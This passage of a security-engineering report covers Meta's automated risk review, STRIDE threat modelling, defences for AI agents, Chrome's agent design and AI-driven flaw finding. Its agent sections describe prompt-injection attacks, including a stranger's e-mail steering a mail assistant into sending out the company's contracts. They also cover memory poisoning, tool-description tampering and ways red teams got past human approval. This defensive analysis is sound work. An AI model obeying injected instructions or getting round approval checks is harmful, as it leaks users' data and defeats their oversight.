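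The assessor reports every two years for 20 years and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say. In its first report, covering October 2020 to April 2021, the assessor found that the foundations of the privacy programme were in place but that "substantial additional work" was needed. In 2023 the FTC cited the gaps the assessor had found when it proposed a much tougher rule, under which Meta could not release any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. Most of the details are blacked out in the public version of the FTC's document, including nearly everything about privacy review, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses were.

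### Meta's move to automated review

For years, people carried out almost all of Meta's risk assessments, and an update could not reach users until an assessor had approved it. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The teams would then verify for themselves that they had met those requirements.

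People would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk and those where the product team wanted more advice. But human review would no longer be the default, and NPR reported that product teams would decide whether to have it. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. In the European Union, decisions about products and user data would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

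Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. It judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive, who asked not to be named, expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said a company that wants both speed and quality will have to use more AI, but that people need to keep a check on it.

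Meta replied that it automates only "low-risk decisions", uses human expertise for "novel and complex issues" and audits the automated decisions. This is compatible with the 90 percent figure, since automating 90 percent of the 10,000 launches in the example would leave 1,000 for people to review, five times the number of high-risk ones. The important question is who decides that a launch is low-risk, and the former staff have a good case on this point. If a team evaluated on speed both describes its product and chooses whether to ask for a human review, most of its errors will probably understate the risk.

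Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He said people write rules in advance for questions that need no "nuanced discussion", such as when a product must delete data, and the system applies them. Issues that the automated review flags or the rules do not cover go to a person.

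This kind of automation is less worrying than a model that assesses each product without fixed rules, because staff can read the rules and correct them. But it still depends on the questionnaire answers, so if a team describes its product wrongly, the system may apply a sound rule to a product it doesn't fit and flag nothing.

In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025), Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, object to using AI for the task at all. They argue that AI can only repeat patterns from its training, so it cannot identify new risks, and that a system trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve similar products. The claim about new risks is too strong, since a capable model can point out a danger that appears in no previous review. The concern about past approvals is sounder, because a system that Meta built to match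 its earlier decisions would reproduce the bad ones too, however capable the model was. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also point out that automation removes employees who might object or become whistleblowers, and they want companies to be required to publish their assessments.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that technology could now handle routine processes. Meta did not say how many jobs it would cut, but *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, on the compliance blog Radical Compliance, put the number at 100 or more and said the affected teams seemed to be those responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*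 reported that the cuts included product risk programme managers. The cuts leave fewer people to check the automated decisions, though they do not show that the reviews got worse.

By March 2026, when Meta published its own fuller account, it had widened its privacy review into a "Risk Review" that also covers safety, security and legal requirements. Protti, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, says that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts used to spend hours gathering information to start one. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, lists the applicable requirements and scans product proposals and code for problems during development. In most cases it does "a first pass" while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases.

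Some of this should help, because a system that reads the code can notice data collection that the team forgot to mention, and an early warning is easier to act on than a late one. But a tired engineer may accept a pre-filled answer without reading it. Protti does not say whether experts check every case or only a sample, but he says Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback", which suggests that many launches go out without anyone on the central team looking at them. He says the results are clear but gives no figures for missed risks, overturned decisions or problems after launch. If Meta handled 30,000 reviews a year at the rates in the earlier example, its system would let 30 high-risk launches through.

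The FTC does not seem to have said publicly whether automated review satisfies the 2020 order. The order requires a review that assesses the risks and safeguards, but its section on reviews does not require a person to do it, so automated reviews might comply if they actually assess the risks. The order is about privacy, so it gives the FTC much less power over automated decisions about violent or false content.

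The FTC's proposal to pause new products is held up by a dispute over who can change the settlement. In January 2025 the Commission rejected several of Meta's objections (Ferguson, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Later that year an appeals court revived Meta's separate challenge (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). In April 2026 the government asked the lower court to reject Meta's renewed motion (MLex, 2026, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*). On 12 November Meta's lawyer was still arguing that only the court had authority over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

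The independent assessor can find out how well the automation works more easily than the court can. It already receives the quarterly list of privacy decisions, so it could pick out the automated ones, recheck a large sample by hand and count the high-risk launches that Meta's system classed as routine.

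## How do architecture review and threat modelling find flaws in a design?

Some flaws are very hard to fix once a product exists because they are part of its basic design. *Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) gives the example of an extension cord with a plug at both ends. It would work, but anyone who plugged it into the wall first would be holding live prongs, and a warning label would not help much. The mail assistant would have the same kind of flaw if its designers let the model send any file to any address.

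Architecture review is the second step on the mail assistant's route to launch. Reviewers usually work from a threat model, a structured account of what the team is building, what could go wrong and what the team will do about it. A team can start a threat model as soon as it has a rough sketch of the system, when the plan is still easy to change.

### Drawing the system and marking the boundaries

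The work begins with a data-flow diagram, which shows where information comes from, where it goes and where the system keeps it. The diagram has four kinds of element:

- External entities are people or systems that the product deals with but does not control. For the mail assistant, these are the user and anyone who writes to the user.
- Processes are running software. The assistant has four: the code that assembles the prompt, the model, the file search and the sending function.
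- Data stores hold information. The assistant uses the mailbox, the company's files and its own memory.
- Data flows are the arrows between the other elements, such as a message passing from the mailbox into the prompt.

The team also writes down its assumptions, for example that the company's login system works, because a threat that is serious under one set of assumptions may be impossible under another.

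Next the team marks the trust boundaries between more and less trusted parts. In the mail assistant, one boundary is where outside mail arrives. A less obvious one is inside the product, where the code pastes a stranger's message into the same prompt as the user's request. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends treating prompt assembly as a security boundary. It also advises teams to map the system as it actually runs, because design documents tend to simplify it and AI systems often fail in the gaps between components.

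Another boundary lies between the model and the function that sends mail. Once the model has read a stranger's text, that text may influence any request the model makes, so the function should treat those requests as untrusted too.

### Listing threats with STRIDE

Microsoft developed a widely used checklist called STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the mail assistant |
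|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another person or program | An outsider forges the finance director's address, and the assistant treats the message as genuine |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or software without permission | An attacker edits a price list, and the assistant quotes the false prices |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | A user denies approving a reply, and no log shows who did |
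| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | A reply to a customer includes a colleague's salary |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | A flood of huge attachments keeps the assistant from handling real mail |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they should not have | A stranger's e-mail makes the assistant open files that only the user may read |

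Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, explain how analysts use the checklist. Each kind of element is open to certain categories of threat. External entities can be a source of spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six categories. For each combination of element and category, the analyst goes through a standard list of more specific threats and keeps those that are possible under the assumptions.

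The lists quickly get long. If the mail assistant has 2 external entities, 4 processes, 3 data stores and 12 data flows, the analyst has 4 + 24 + 9 + 36 = 73 combinations to consider, and each may lead to several threats. Analysts therefore often group similar elements and examine each group once.

Another version of STRIDE examines the interactions between elements instead of each element separately. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) compared the two versions in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*. The teams that examined interactions did somewhat better, but the differences in speed and precision were not significant, according to the summary in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024).

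### Choosing protections and checking that they exist

For each threat, the team can remove the feature, restrict what it can do, add a check or accept the risk. Teams have traditionally ranked threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft advises against this for AI products with very many users, because a disaster with a tiny likelihood can rank low even though it will eventually happen to someone. It recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood to choose the type of response. People can handle rare but severe failures case by case, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

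Microsoft also recommends deciding early what the system should never do. A rule for the mail assistant might be that it never sends a company file to an outside address unless the user has approved both the file and the recipient. Rules like this are easier to check than a general aim such as "protect confidential data".

The last step is to confirm that the team built the protections. Teams can easily neglect this step because a threat model can look complete even when the code lacks many of the protections it lists. Each protection needs an owner and a test that fails if the protection is missing. For the rule about files, a tester could make the model request a forbidden message and confirm that the sending code blocks it. The team can repeat the test whenever the model changes. Microsoft has released a tool called ASSERT that helps turn written rules for an AI system's behaviour into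 repeatable tests.

### What reviewers look for in agents

STRIDE can miss an attack on an agent if analysts look at only one component at a time. For example, a stranger sends an e-mail, and the assistant reads it, searches files the user is allowed to open, and sends a message from the user's account. Each step is permitted, but together they give the company's contracts to a stranger. For this reason, Schneider argues in *Threat modeling agentic AI* that analysts should apply STRIDE to the whole path of an attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that detection tools can miss an attack that crosses several layers if each tool monitors only one.

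In STRIDE, the result is elevation of privilege, since the stranger has gained the user's privileges. But an analyst will probably notice this only after tracing the stranger's text from the mailbox through the model to the sending function.

Microsoft introduced new threat-modelling methods for agents in the year to June 2026 and taught them in workshops that drew more than 3,000 engineers. It names four risks that the methods are meant to find: tool misuse, permission escalation, memory poisoning and cross-agent interference. It does not define them, but its other publications give a fair idea of what each involves.

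Tool misuse is when an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes an attack on a finance agent through one of its tool descriptions. Agents read these descriptions to learn what each tool does, so an attacker who adds instructions to one can alter the agent's behaviour without changing any code. Many agents connect to their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Security researchers recorded 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). Microsoft recommends locking every outside tool to a specific version and reviewing changes to its description as carefully as changes to code.

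Permission escalation occurs when an agent gains permissions beyond those it was given. In a system with several agents, an attacker who controls one might have it tell the coordinating agent that it has a manager's permissions. If the coordinator accepts the claim, the attacker gets those permissions. To guard against this, the system should verify each agent's identity cryptographically and ignore what agents claim about their own roles.

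Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious information in an agent's memory. Microsoft gives the example of a user who repeatedly tells a human-resources agent that a manager is "trusted and pre‑approved", until the agent stores this as a fact. An attacker needs to succeed only once. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* suggests requiring outside validation of every change to the memory, limiting which components can use it, and controlling the format of what it holds.

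Cross-agent interference seems to cover cases where one agent misleads or disrupts another. For instance, if several agents share a memory, a false entry from one can affect them all. *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, recommends trusting a message from another agent only as much as the worst input that agent might have received.

Microsoft's 2026 update to its list of agent failures added some that reviewers could easily miss. An agent that works by looking at a screen may obey text too small for a person to read. An agent may also reveal the names of its tools or the rules for when it asks for approval, sometimes just because someone asks. This would be mostly embarrassing in a chatbot, but with an agent, an attacker can learn which actions are available and how to avoid the checks.

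### The mail assistant's threat model

A shortened threat model for the mail assistant might look like this:

| Component | Threat | Mitigation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Hidden instructions tell the assistant to find sales contracts and send them out | Mark outside text as untrusted; turn off file search while the assistant handles outside mail, unless the user asks for a file | The model may still obey instructions that need no files, such as changing the tone or content of a reply |
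| File search | The assistant collects more files than the task needs | Search only folders relevant to the user's request | Those folders may contain secrets too |
| Sending function | The assistant sends private information to the wrong person | Ask the user to approve the real recipient, text and attachments | The user may approve without reading |
| Memory | An e-mail plants a false rule, such as "always copy this address" | Require the user's approval for new rules, and record where each came from | A false fact may look harmless |
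| Travel-booking agent | It falsely claims that the user has approved a purchase | Check the approval in the company's own records | It may misuse an approval that is real |

The first row, the attempt to steal the sales contracts, is the central case. The attacker can get round a rule that lets the assistant write only to people the user already corresponds with, or to the sender of the message it is answering, by emailing the user and asking for the contracts in a reply. The rule allows this because the reply goes to the sender.

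A better design restricts what the assistant can reach while it handles the stranger's message. Ordinary code turns off the file search unless the user asks for a particular file. The model may still follow the hidden instructions, but it cannot fetch the contracts. It could still reveal information from earlier messages in the conversation, so the code should also limit which of them it receives.

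This makes the product less useful, because when a customer writes to ask for a price, the assistant can no longer look it up without the user's help. The product manager may reasonably want an exception for the public price list, and the reviewer could agree if that list is in a separate folder with nothing confidential in it. Much of architecture review is negotiating changes like this one. Microsoft says that if a team cannot defend a feature without unacceptable harm to people, the team should rethink the feature rather than accept the risk.

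### How Google limited Chrome's agent

Google faced a similar problem when it built an agent into Chrome that can click, type and shop for the user. Parker (2025) describes the design on behalf of the browser's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Parker does not describe the reviews that led to it, but each protection corresponds to a threat that a reviewer could have identified.

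The main model reads web pages and plans what to do next. Google trains it on known attacks and marks outside text as such, but Parker still calls the model "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. The rest of the design therefore has to limit the damage if an attack succeeds.

A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly. If the user asked for a T-shirt, the critic should allow the agent to put one in the basket but stop it from opening the user's e-mail. After a veto, the main model tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

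An attacker may be able to influence what the critic sees, because the main model proposes actions after reading the page. The critic could also miss a fake product review that steers the agent towards a worse T-shirt, since the resulting action would still fit the user's goal. The critic is itself a model and can make mistakes, so Google Cloud's later claim that it "vetoes the action instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent is too confident.

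Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use, with one list of sites it can read and another of sites where it can also click and type. If the user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might read the recipe site and fill a basket at a grocery site, but a hidden instruction to visit the user's bank would fail because the bank is unrelated to the task. These limits extend Chrome's earlier Site Isolation project to agents. Chrome also allows the model to write only web addresses that are known and public, because an attacker could have the agent hide stolen data in an address.

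The browser enforces these limits with ordinary code, but a model, a variant of the critic, decides whether a new site is relevant. The first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Even the full design would not stop an attack that stays within the permitted sites, such as one made through a comment on the grocery site.

Finally, the agent asks the user to confirm sensitive steps. It asks before visiting certain banking or medical sites, which Chrome identifies from a fixed list, and before signing in with a saved password, which the model cannot access. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, it "will try to pause" and either ask permission or let the user finish the step. The word "try" suggests that the agent may sometimes fail to recognise a sensitive step.

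Human confirmation is also a less reliable safeguard than it seems. Microsoft reported in June 2026 that its AI red team had bypassed human approval more consistently than it had exploited any other failure over the previous year. Some users grew tired of requests and approved them automatically. In other cases the testers split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to need approval.

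Microsoft recommends showing each part of a combined action separately, asking for approval more often when actions are hard to undo, and basing the approval request on the actual command rather than the agent's description of it. The mail assistant's request should therefore read "Send contracts.xlsx to this outside address", even if the model describes the action as "Send the follow-up".

### How many threats analysts miss

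All of this depends on someone noticing the threat. A 2015 study by Scandariato and colleagues measured how well people do this with STRIDE. Over two years, 41 master's students in computer science worked in ten teams to analyse a digital publishing system. Two security experts then compared each team's report with the standard threats that applied to the system.

The teams in the study were right about 81% of the threats they reported, on average (precision), but found 36% of the threats that applied (recall). They found about 1.8 correct threats an hour, not counting the time they spent writing them up.

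Teams varied widely around the average. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The median team found about a quarter of the threats. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more, and the students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. In a third year, four teams with 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had login and permission controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall was 0.31.

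Professionals might do better than students, although these students had more training than many practitioners. The researchers cite a report that most people who did threat modelling at Microsoft had at most two hours of training. The recall figure also measures coverage of a standard catalogue, and missing a catalogue item is not always as serious as missing a flaw that an attacker could use.

The exercise still seems to have helped. In the third year, the researchers asked the teams to specify security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team neglected authentication (how the system confirms who someone is), even though the instructions mentioned it. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted connections and time limits on login sessions. Some of the improvement may have come from spending more time with the system.

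Threats can also be correct but too vague to act on. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with partners in the car industry, a team using STRIDE listed 27 threats. None was wrong, but 15 lacked enough detail to identify an attack or a weakness. "An attacker could steal data" is true of almost every product, and an engineer cannot tell from it what to change.

### Language models as threat modellers

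Language models can produce long lists of threats quickly, and researchers have begun to test how good the lists are. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models that six tools produced for two applications with biometric login, and compared them with the work of novice and expert humans. The tools did poorly overall and were particularly weak at finding the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports somewhat better results from three language models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some missing from the answer key, but their work lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's.

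Models' scores depend heavily on what the test counts. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud. The best result covered 98.7 percent of the STRIDE categories in the experts' answers, but no model covered more than 49.9 percent of the codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a much more detailed catalogue of attack techniques. The STRIDE score is not very informative, because a model could do well by naming nearly all six categories for every system.

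In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared each tool's list of threats with a better reference, the 70 known flaws in two applications that developers had deliberately made vulnerable. Their own tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, listed threats that matched 65 of the flaws. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library, matched 39 and missed all 10 flaws in an AI customer-support feature.

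The comparison favours the new tool because its developers ran the test, combined two of its runs on the larger application, and did not count false alarms. With only its best single run on that application, it would have covered 61 flaws, still far more than Microsoft's tool. GPT-5 might also have seen the applications in training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

These figures suggest that a team using only an older template-based tool will miss many AI-specific flaws. They do not show that models beat people, because the students analysed a different system with a different answer key. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested and can probably find more flaws. For now, a sensible arrangement is to have a model produce several lists of threats, and have people who know the product remove the irrelevant ones and look for what is missing.

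### Making a class of flaw impossible

Since analysts miss so much, Google also tries to reduce the number of flaws there are to find. Kern recommends stating security requirements as invariants, properties that must hold whatever a user or attacker does. For example, a database must never treat text from a user as a command. The usual approach is to tell developers how to write safe queries and have reviewers look for mistakes, but a large program may have thousands of places where developers could make one. If they get each of 1,000 places right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all are right is about 37 percent.

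Google instead builds the rule into the shared frameworks that its developers use. The database function accepts only commands made from trusted text, and user input has to enter separately as data. If a developer mixes the two, the program will not compile. Reviewers can then concentrate on the framework rather than look for the same mistake in every product.

*Secure by Design* (Dworken and Weichselbaum, 2025) reports that Google reduced cross-site scripting flaws by more than a factor of ten while the number of its web applications grew. These flaws let an attacker run code in another person's browser through a website that person trusts. Over three years, Google received on average less than one report of such a flaw a year across all the hundreds of complex applications that fully used the frameworks. Google also automated launch reviews for products built on the frameworks, which saves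 the central team's time.

The figures come from Google and count only reported flaws, so some may remain undiscovered. But Google was paying outsiders larger rewards for finding flaws over the same period, so it is unlikely that reports fell because people stopped looking. This is some of the strongest public evidence that changing how a company builds software can replace part of its review work. The main drawback is the cost of moving old code to the frameworks, which Kern says can be very significant.

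No equivalent of the database framework seems to be known for prompt injection. The framework works because a database can accept commands and data separately, and a language model cannot. In December 2025 Parker called the problem an "open challenge", and in June 2026 Microsoft still found that injection through outside content was the most reliable way into the agents it tested. The Frontier Model Forum also describes defences against prompt injection as ongoing work.

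A framework could still make some of the consequences impossible. If every agent in a company had to send files through the same function, and that function required the user to choose both the file and the recipient, this rule would hold whatever the model had read. Reviewers would need to check the function only once and confirm that no agent could bypass it. The function would stop the mail assistant from sending the contracts as attachments, but not from writing a false or misleading reply.

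## What do code scanning and penetration testing check?

Engineers can still make mistakes when they turn a sound design into code. The mail assistant's threat model may require the file search to respect each user's permissions, but an engineer may forget the check in one function. Code scanning uses automated tools to search for such mistakes. In a penetration test, people or, increasingly, AI systems try to break into the working product.

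### Four kinds of automated check

Static analysis examines source code without running it. A simple tool looks for commands that programmers often misuse. A better one traces data through the program and warns if, say, text from an e-mail can end up in a database command. Static analysis can cover code that users rarely trigger, and it is quick enough to run on every change.

The main weakness of static scanning is that it can flag lines an attacker has no way to exploit. Taesoo Kim, who leads a Microsoft lab for AI-based security research, explains in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that the attacker's input must be able both to reach the line and to create the conditions that trigger the fault. Static tools often cannot tell whether either condition holds, so they produce false alarms, and developers who get hundreds of those may stop reading the warnings. The tools also miss errors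 that look like normal code. For example, a tool will not detect that a function opens a file without checking permissions unless someone has written a rule that requires the check.

Dynamic testing runs the program and feeds it inputs, such as damaged attachments or requests from someone who has not logged in. A crash or a leak is good evidence of a fault because it happened while the program was running. But the test covers only the code its inputs reach. If testers never send the mail assistant a calendar invitation, they won't find a fault in how it handles invitations.

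Secret scanning looks for passwords and access keys left in code, settings or logs. Many keys have a recognisable format, which makes them easy to find, but an ordinary password can look like any other word. The scan should include old versions of the code, since deleting a key from the latest version leaves it in the earlier ones. The team has to replace any exposed key, because someone may already have copied it. The scan doesn't check whether a key gives too much access, so a properly stored key that opens every mailbox in the company would pass.

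Component checks examine code that other people wrote, which makes up a large part of most products. A tool lists every outside package and its version, including packages that other packages require, and compares the list with public catalogues of known flaws. The tool cannot find flaws that nobody has reported, and a match does not prove that the product uses the faulty part of the package. If a flaw like the one in Log4j is discovered after launch, the company can use the list to find which products contain the affected package.

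For AI products, the components include downloaded models and datasets. Some model file formats can run code when loaded, so a model from a public website can carry malicious software. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of a scanner that inspects model files, including those customers bring themselves, and blocks suspect ones before deployment. Such a scan is much less useful against harmful behaviour that a model learned in training, because that behaviour is spread across billions of numbers rather than written in a line of code. Tests of the model's behaviour are more likely to detect it.

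The team can record where a dataset came from, search it for personal information and compare its digital fingerprint with the publisher's. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the file since publication, but the original data may still be poor.

A product can pass all four checks and still be unsafe as a whole. Microsoft gives the example of a cloud service whose code, identity settings and network rules each pass review. An attacker can still get in by combining three weaknesses: one service trusts another too readily, an access token covers more than it needs to, and a deployment setting exposes an internal interface to a neighbouring network.

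### A penetration test, from scope to retest

A penetration tester looks for such routes in the running product. The test starts with a written agreement on scope and rules. For the mail assistant, the scope might cover the web interface, the file search and the sending function, but not the payroll system or any real employee's mail. The testers get two ordinary accounts on a copy of the product filled with invented messages and files. The rules list whom to phone if something breaks and require testers to stop once they have shown that an attack works. A narrow scope makes the test safer and cheaper, but the report then covers nothing outside it.

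In the next step, reconnaissance, the testers list the product's pages and interfaces, note its software versions and error messages, and compare what the two accounts can do. This work goes faster if they have the threat model and the source code.

Testers then try to exploit the weak points. Suppose they have two accounts, one for a sales representative and one for a personnel manager. The search correctly hides personnel files from the sales account, but the function that opens files does not check which account is making the request. A tester using the sales account can therefore open a fake salary list that only the personnel manager should be able to read.

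This is an ordinary access-control error that could occur in any file-sharing product. The attack does not involve the language model, so training the model to resist hidden instructions would not prevent it. The assistant makes the consequences worse, however, because an agent following a stranger's instructions could open hundreds of files in the time a snooping employee needs to open one.

The testers write up each weakness in a report. The entry for this one might read:

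| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The file-opening function does not check the user's permissions |
| Severity | High, because any employee could read confidential files |
| Evidence | The steps taken from the sales account, with a picture of the invented salary list |
| Cause | The code checks permissions when it lists search results, but not when it opens a file |
| Repair | Check permissions in the shared file service on every request |
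| Owner and deadline | The file-search engineers, before launch |
| Retest | Repeat the attempt, then try previews, downloads and attachments |

The retest needs to go beyond the original steps because developers sometimes block only the route described in the report. If they add a check to the "open" button but not to the preview, the preview still exposes the same salary list.

People often confuse a penetration test with threat modelling or a red-team exercise. Threat modelling analyses a design on paper, while a penetration test needs a working system, in which testers record as many weaknesses as they can find within the agreed scope. In a red-team exercise, the team pursues a goal, such as reading the finance director's mail, with few limits on how they reach it, and they might deceive staff. They may leave many other flaws unrecorded if their first route succeeds, but the exercise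 also tests whether anyone notices the attack, which a penetration test announced in advance usually does not.

### AI systems that search for flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations check their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Microsoft joined, and announced in *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape* that it plans to build similar advanced models into the SDL to find flaws and develop fixes.

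By May it had a system to show. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 specialised AI agents running on several different models. It works in five stages:

1. It indexes the code, studies past changes and maps where an attacker could get in.
2. Agents scan the code for possible flaws, most of them looking for one particular type.
3. Other agents argue for and against each candidate.
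4. The system merges duplicates.
5. Where it can, it builds an input that triggers the flaw, such as a PDF file that crashes the program reading it.

Kim says his team modelled the debate on its own experience with developers, who often first respond to a bug report by saying the program is meant to work that way. One agent therefore argues as a defensive developer and another as an attacker. A general-purpose model finds more than half of the bugs, but these tend to be shallow, and the specialised agents look for the rest. MDASH also uses conventional analysis tools, which trace data through a program much faster and more cheaply than a language model can.

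One of the flaws it found in Windows was in a service that sets up secure network connections. The service copied a record but not the memory that the record pointed to. Two parts of the program then each released that memory as if it were the only owner, which could let an outsider take over the machine without a password. The error involved six source files, so a simpler scan that checks one file at a time could not have revealed it. The best clue was another place in the same code where the programmers had copied the memory correctly.

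Microsoft credits MDASH with helping to find 16 Windows flaws that it disclosed in May, four of them critical. It also published results from several tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Unpublished practice driver with 21 planted flaws | All 21 found, no false alarms |
| Five years of confirmed flaws in a Windows logging component | 96 percent of 28 |
| Five years of confirmed flaws in the Windows networking component | All 7 |
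| CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known flaws | 88.45 percent in May, 96.55 percent by June |

The planted flaws are a fair test in one respect, since the driver had never been public and no model could have seen the answers in training. But with only 21 flaws, a system that finds 87 percent of such flaws on average would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. In a test with seven flaws, a system that finds 65 percent on average would get a perfect score about as often.

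The specialised agents may also have had an advantage in the two tests on old Windows flaws that they won't have with new ones, because Microsoft built them by studying past flaws and their fixes, which may have included some of the 35 in the tests. Microsoft warns that the results do not predict how many future flaws the system will find. In CyberGym, the system receives a general description of each flaw and has to reproduce it, which is easier than searching a product for unknown flaws. The 16 new flaws are better evidence that MDASH works on real code, though they don't show how many it missed.

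Kim names two kinds of flaw that remain hard to find: leaks through side effects such as timing, and code that departs from a formal specification. Permission errors can sometimes be found. Anthropic's public list of Glasswing findings (2026) includes one in Gitea, a program for storing source code, where a key could gain extra privileges and expose data from other projects. This flaw resembles the mail assistant's file-search error.

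Microsoft now uses MDASH on unreleased products. Kim says that Windows developers have added it to their build process and that, before certain releases, teams get what amounts to an automated penetration test. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) adds that people still evaluate the findings and review the code of the fixes.

A separate internal system looks for combinations of weaknesses like the one in the cloud-service example. Microsoft says that the system does in hours what used to take experts weeks, and that its engineers have confirmed more than 90 percent of the findings. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it does not measure how many weaknesses the system misses.

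Amazon sells similar tools to its customers. AWS's *securityagent* documentation lists reviews of design documents and proposed code changes, as well as penetration tests on demand. SecurityWeek (2025) reported when AWS first showed the tool that the testing agent plans its tests using the customer's security requirements, design documents and source code, then adjusts the plan based on what it finds. The penetration tests became generally available in March, and AWS (2026) says the results include severity scores, steps to reproduce each flaw and suggested fixes.

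AWS now markets the tool as AWS Continuum and charges $50 per task-hour. It says the cost of manual tests has limited customers to testing only their most critical applications, once a quarter or once a year. At AWS's price, a team could afford to repeat the test after every large change, which suits AI products because they change often. The tool also tries to exploit each weakness before reporting it, which should reduce false alarms, but AWS gave no figure in its launch announcement for how many flaws the tool misses.

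### From finding flaws to fixing them

Finding flaws faster helps only if someone can check and fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Some open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

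The backlog has grown since then. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, most of them without that outside review, and knew of 629 that had a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes the company's figures from 8 October, when it had about 29,000 candidates and had reviewed some 6,000. In less than four weeks, the number of candidates grew by almost 9,000, while people reviewed only a few hundred more.

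Critics doubt that all these findings are useful. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, points to 1,654 duplicates and questions how Anthropic can still report that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains this, since its definition of the rate includes duplicates and genuine bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix. The figure therefore shows that the models rarely report bugs that don't exist, but a report counted as correct may still be of little use to a maintainer.

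VulnCheck also counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of Anthropic's own total. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two accounts and found some of the criticism justified and some based on a misreading. It also notes that the public figures leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Reports that no human has checked can be much less accurate. VulnCheck says that the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer self-service scanner. It confirmed six as low-severity flaws, about a quarter of those it had assessed, and had yet to assess the other nine. This is a single, heavily examined project, so other maintainers may get better results. It still shows how a company can speed up its own work by leaving others to triage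 the reports.

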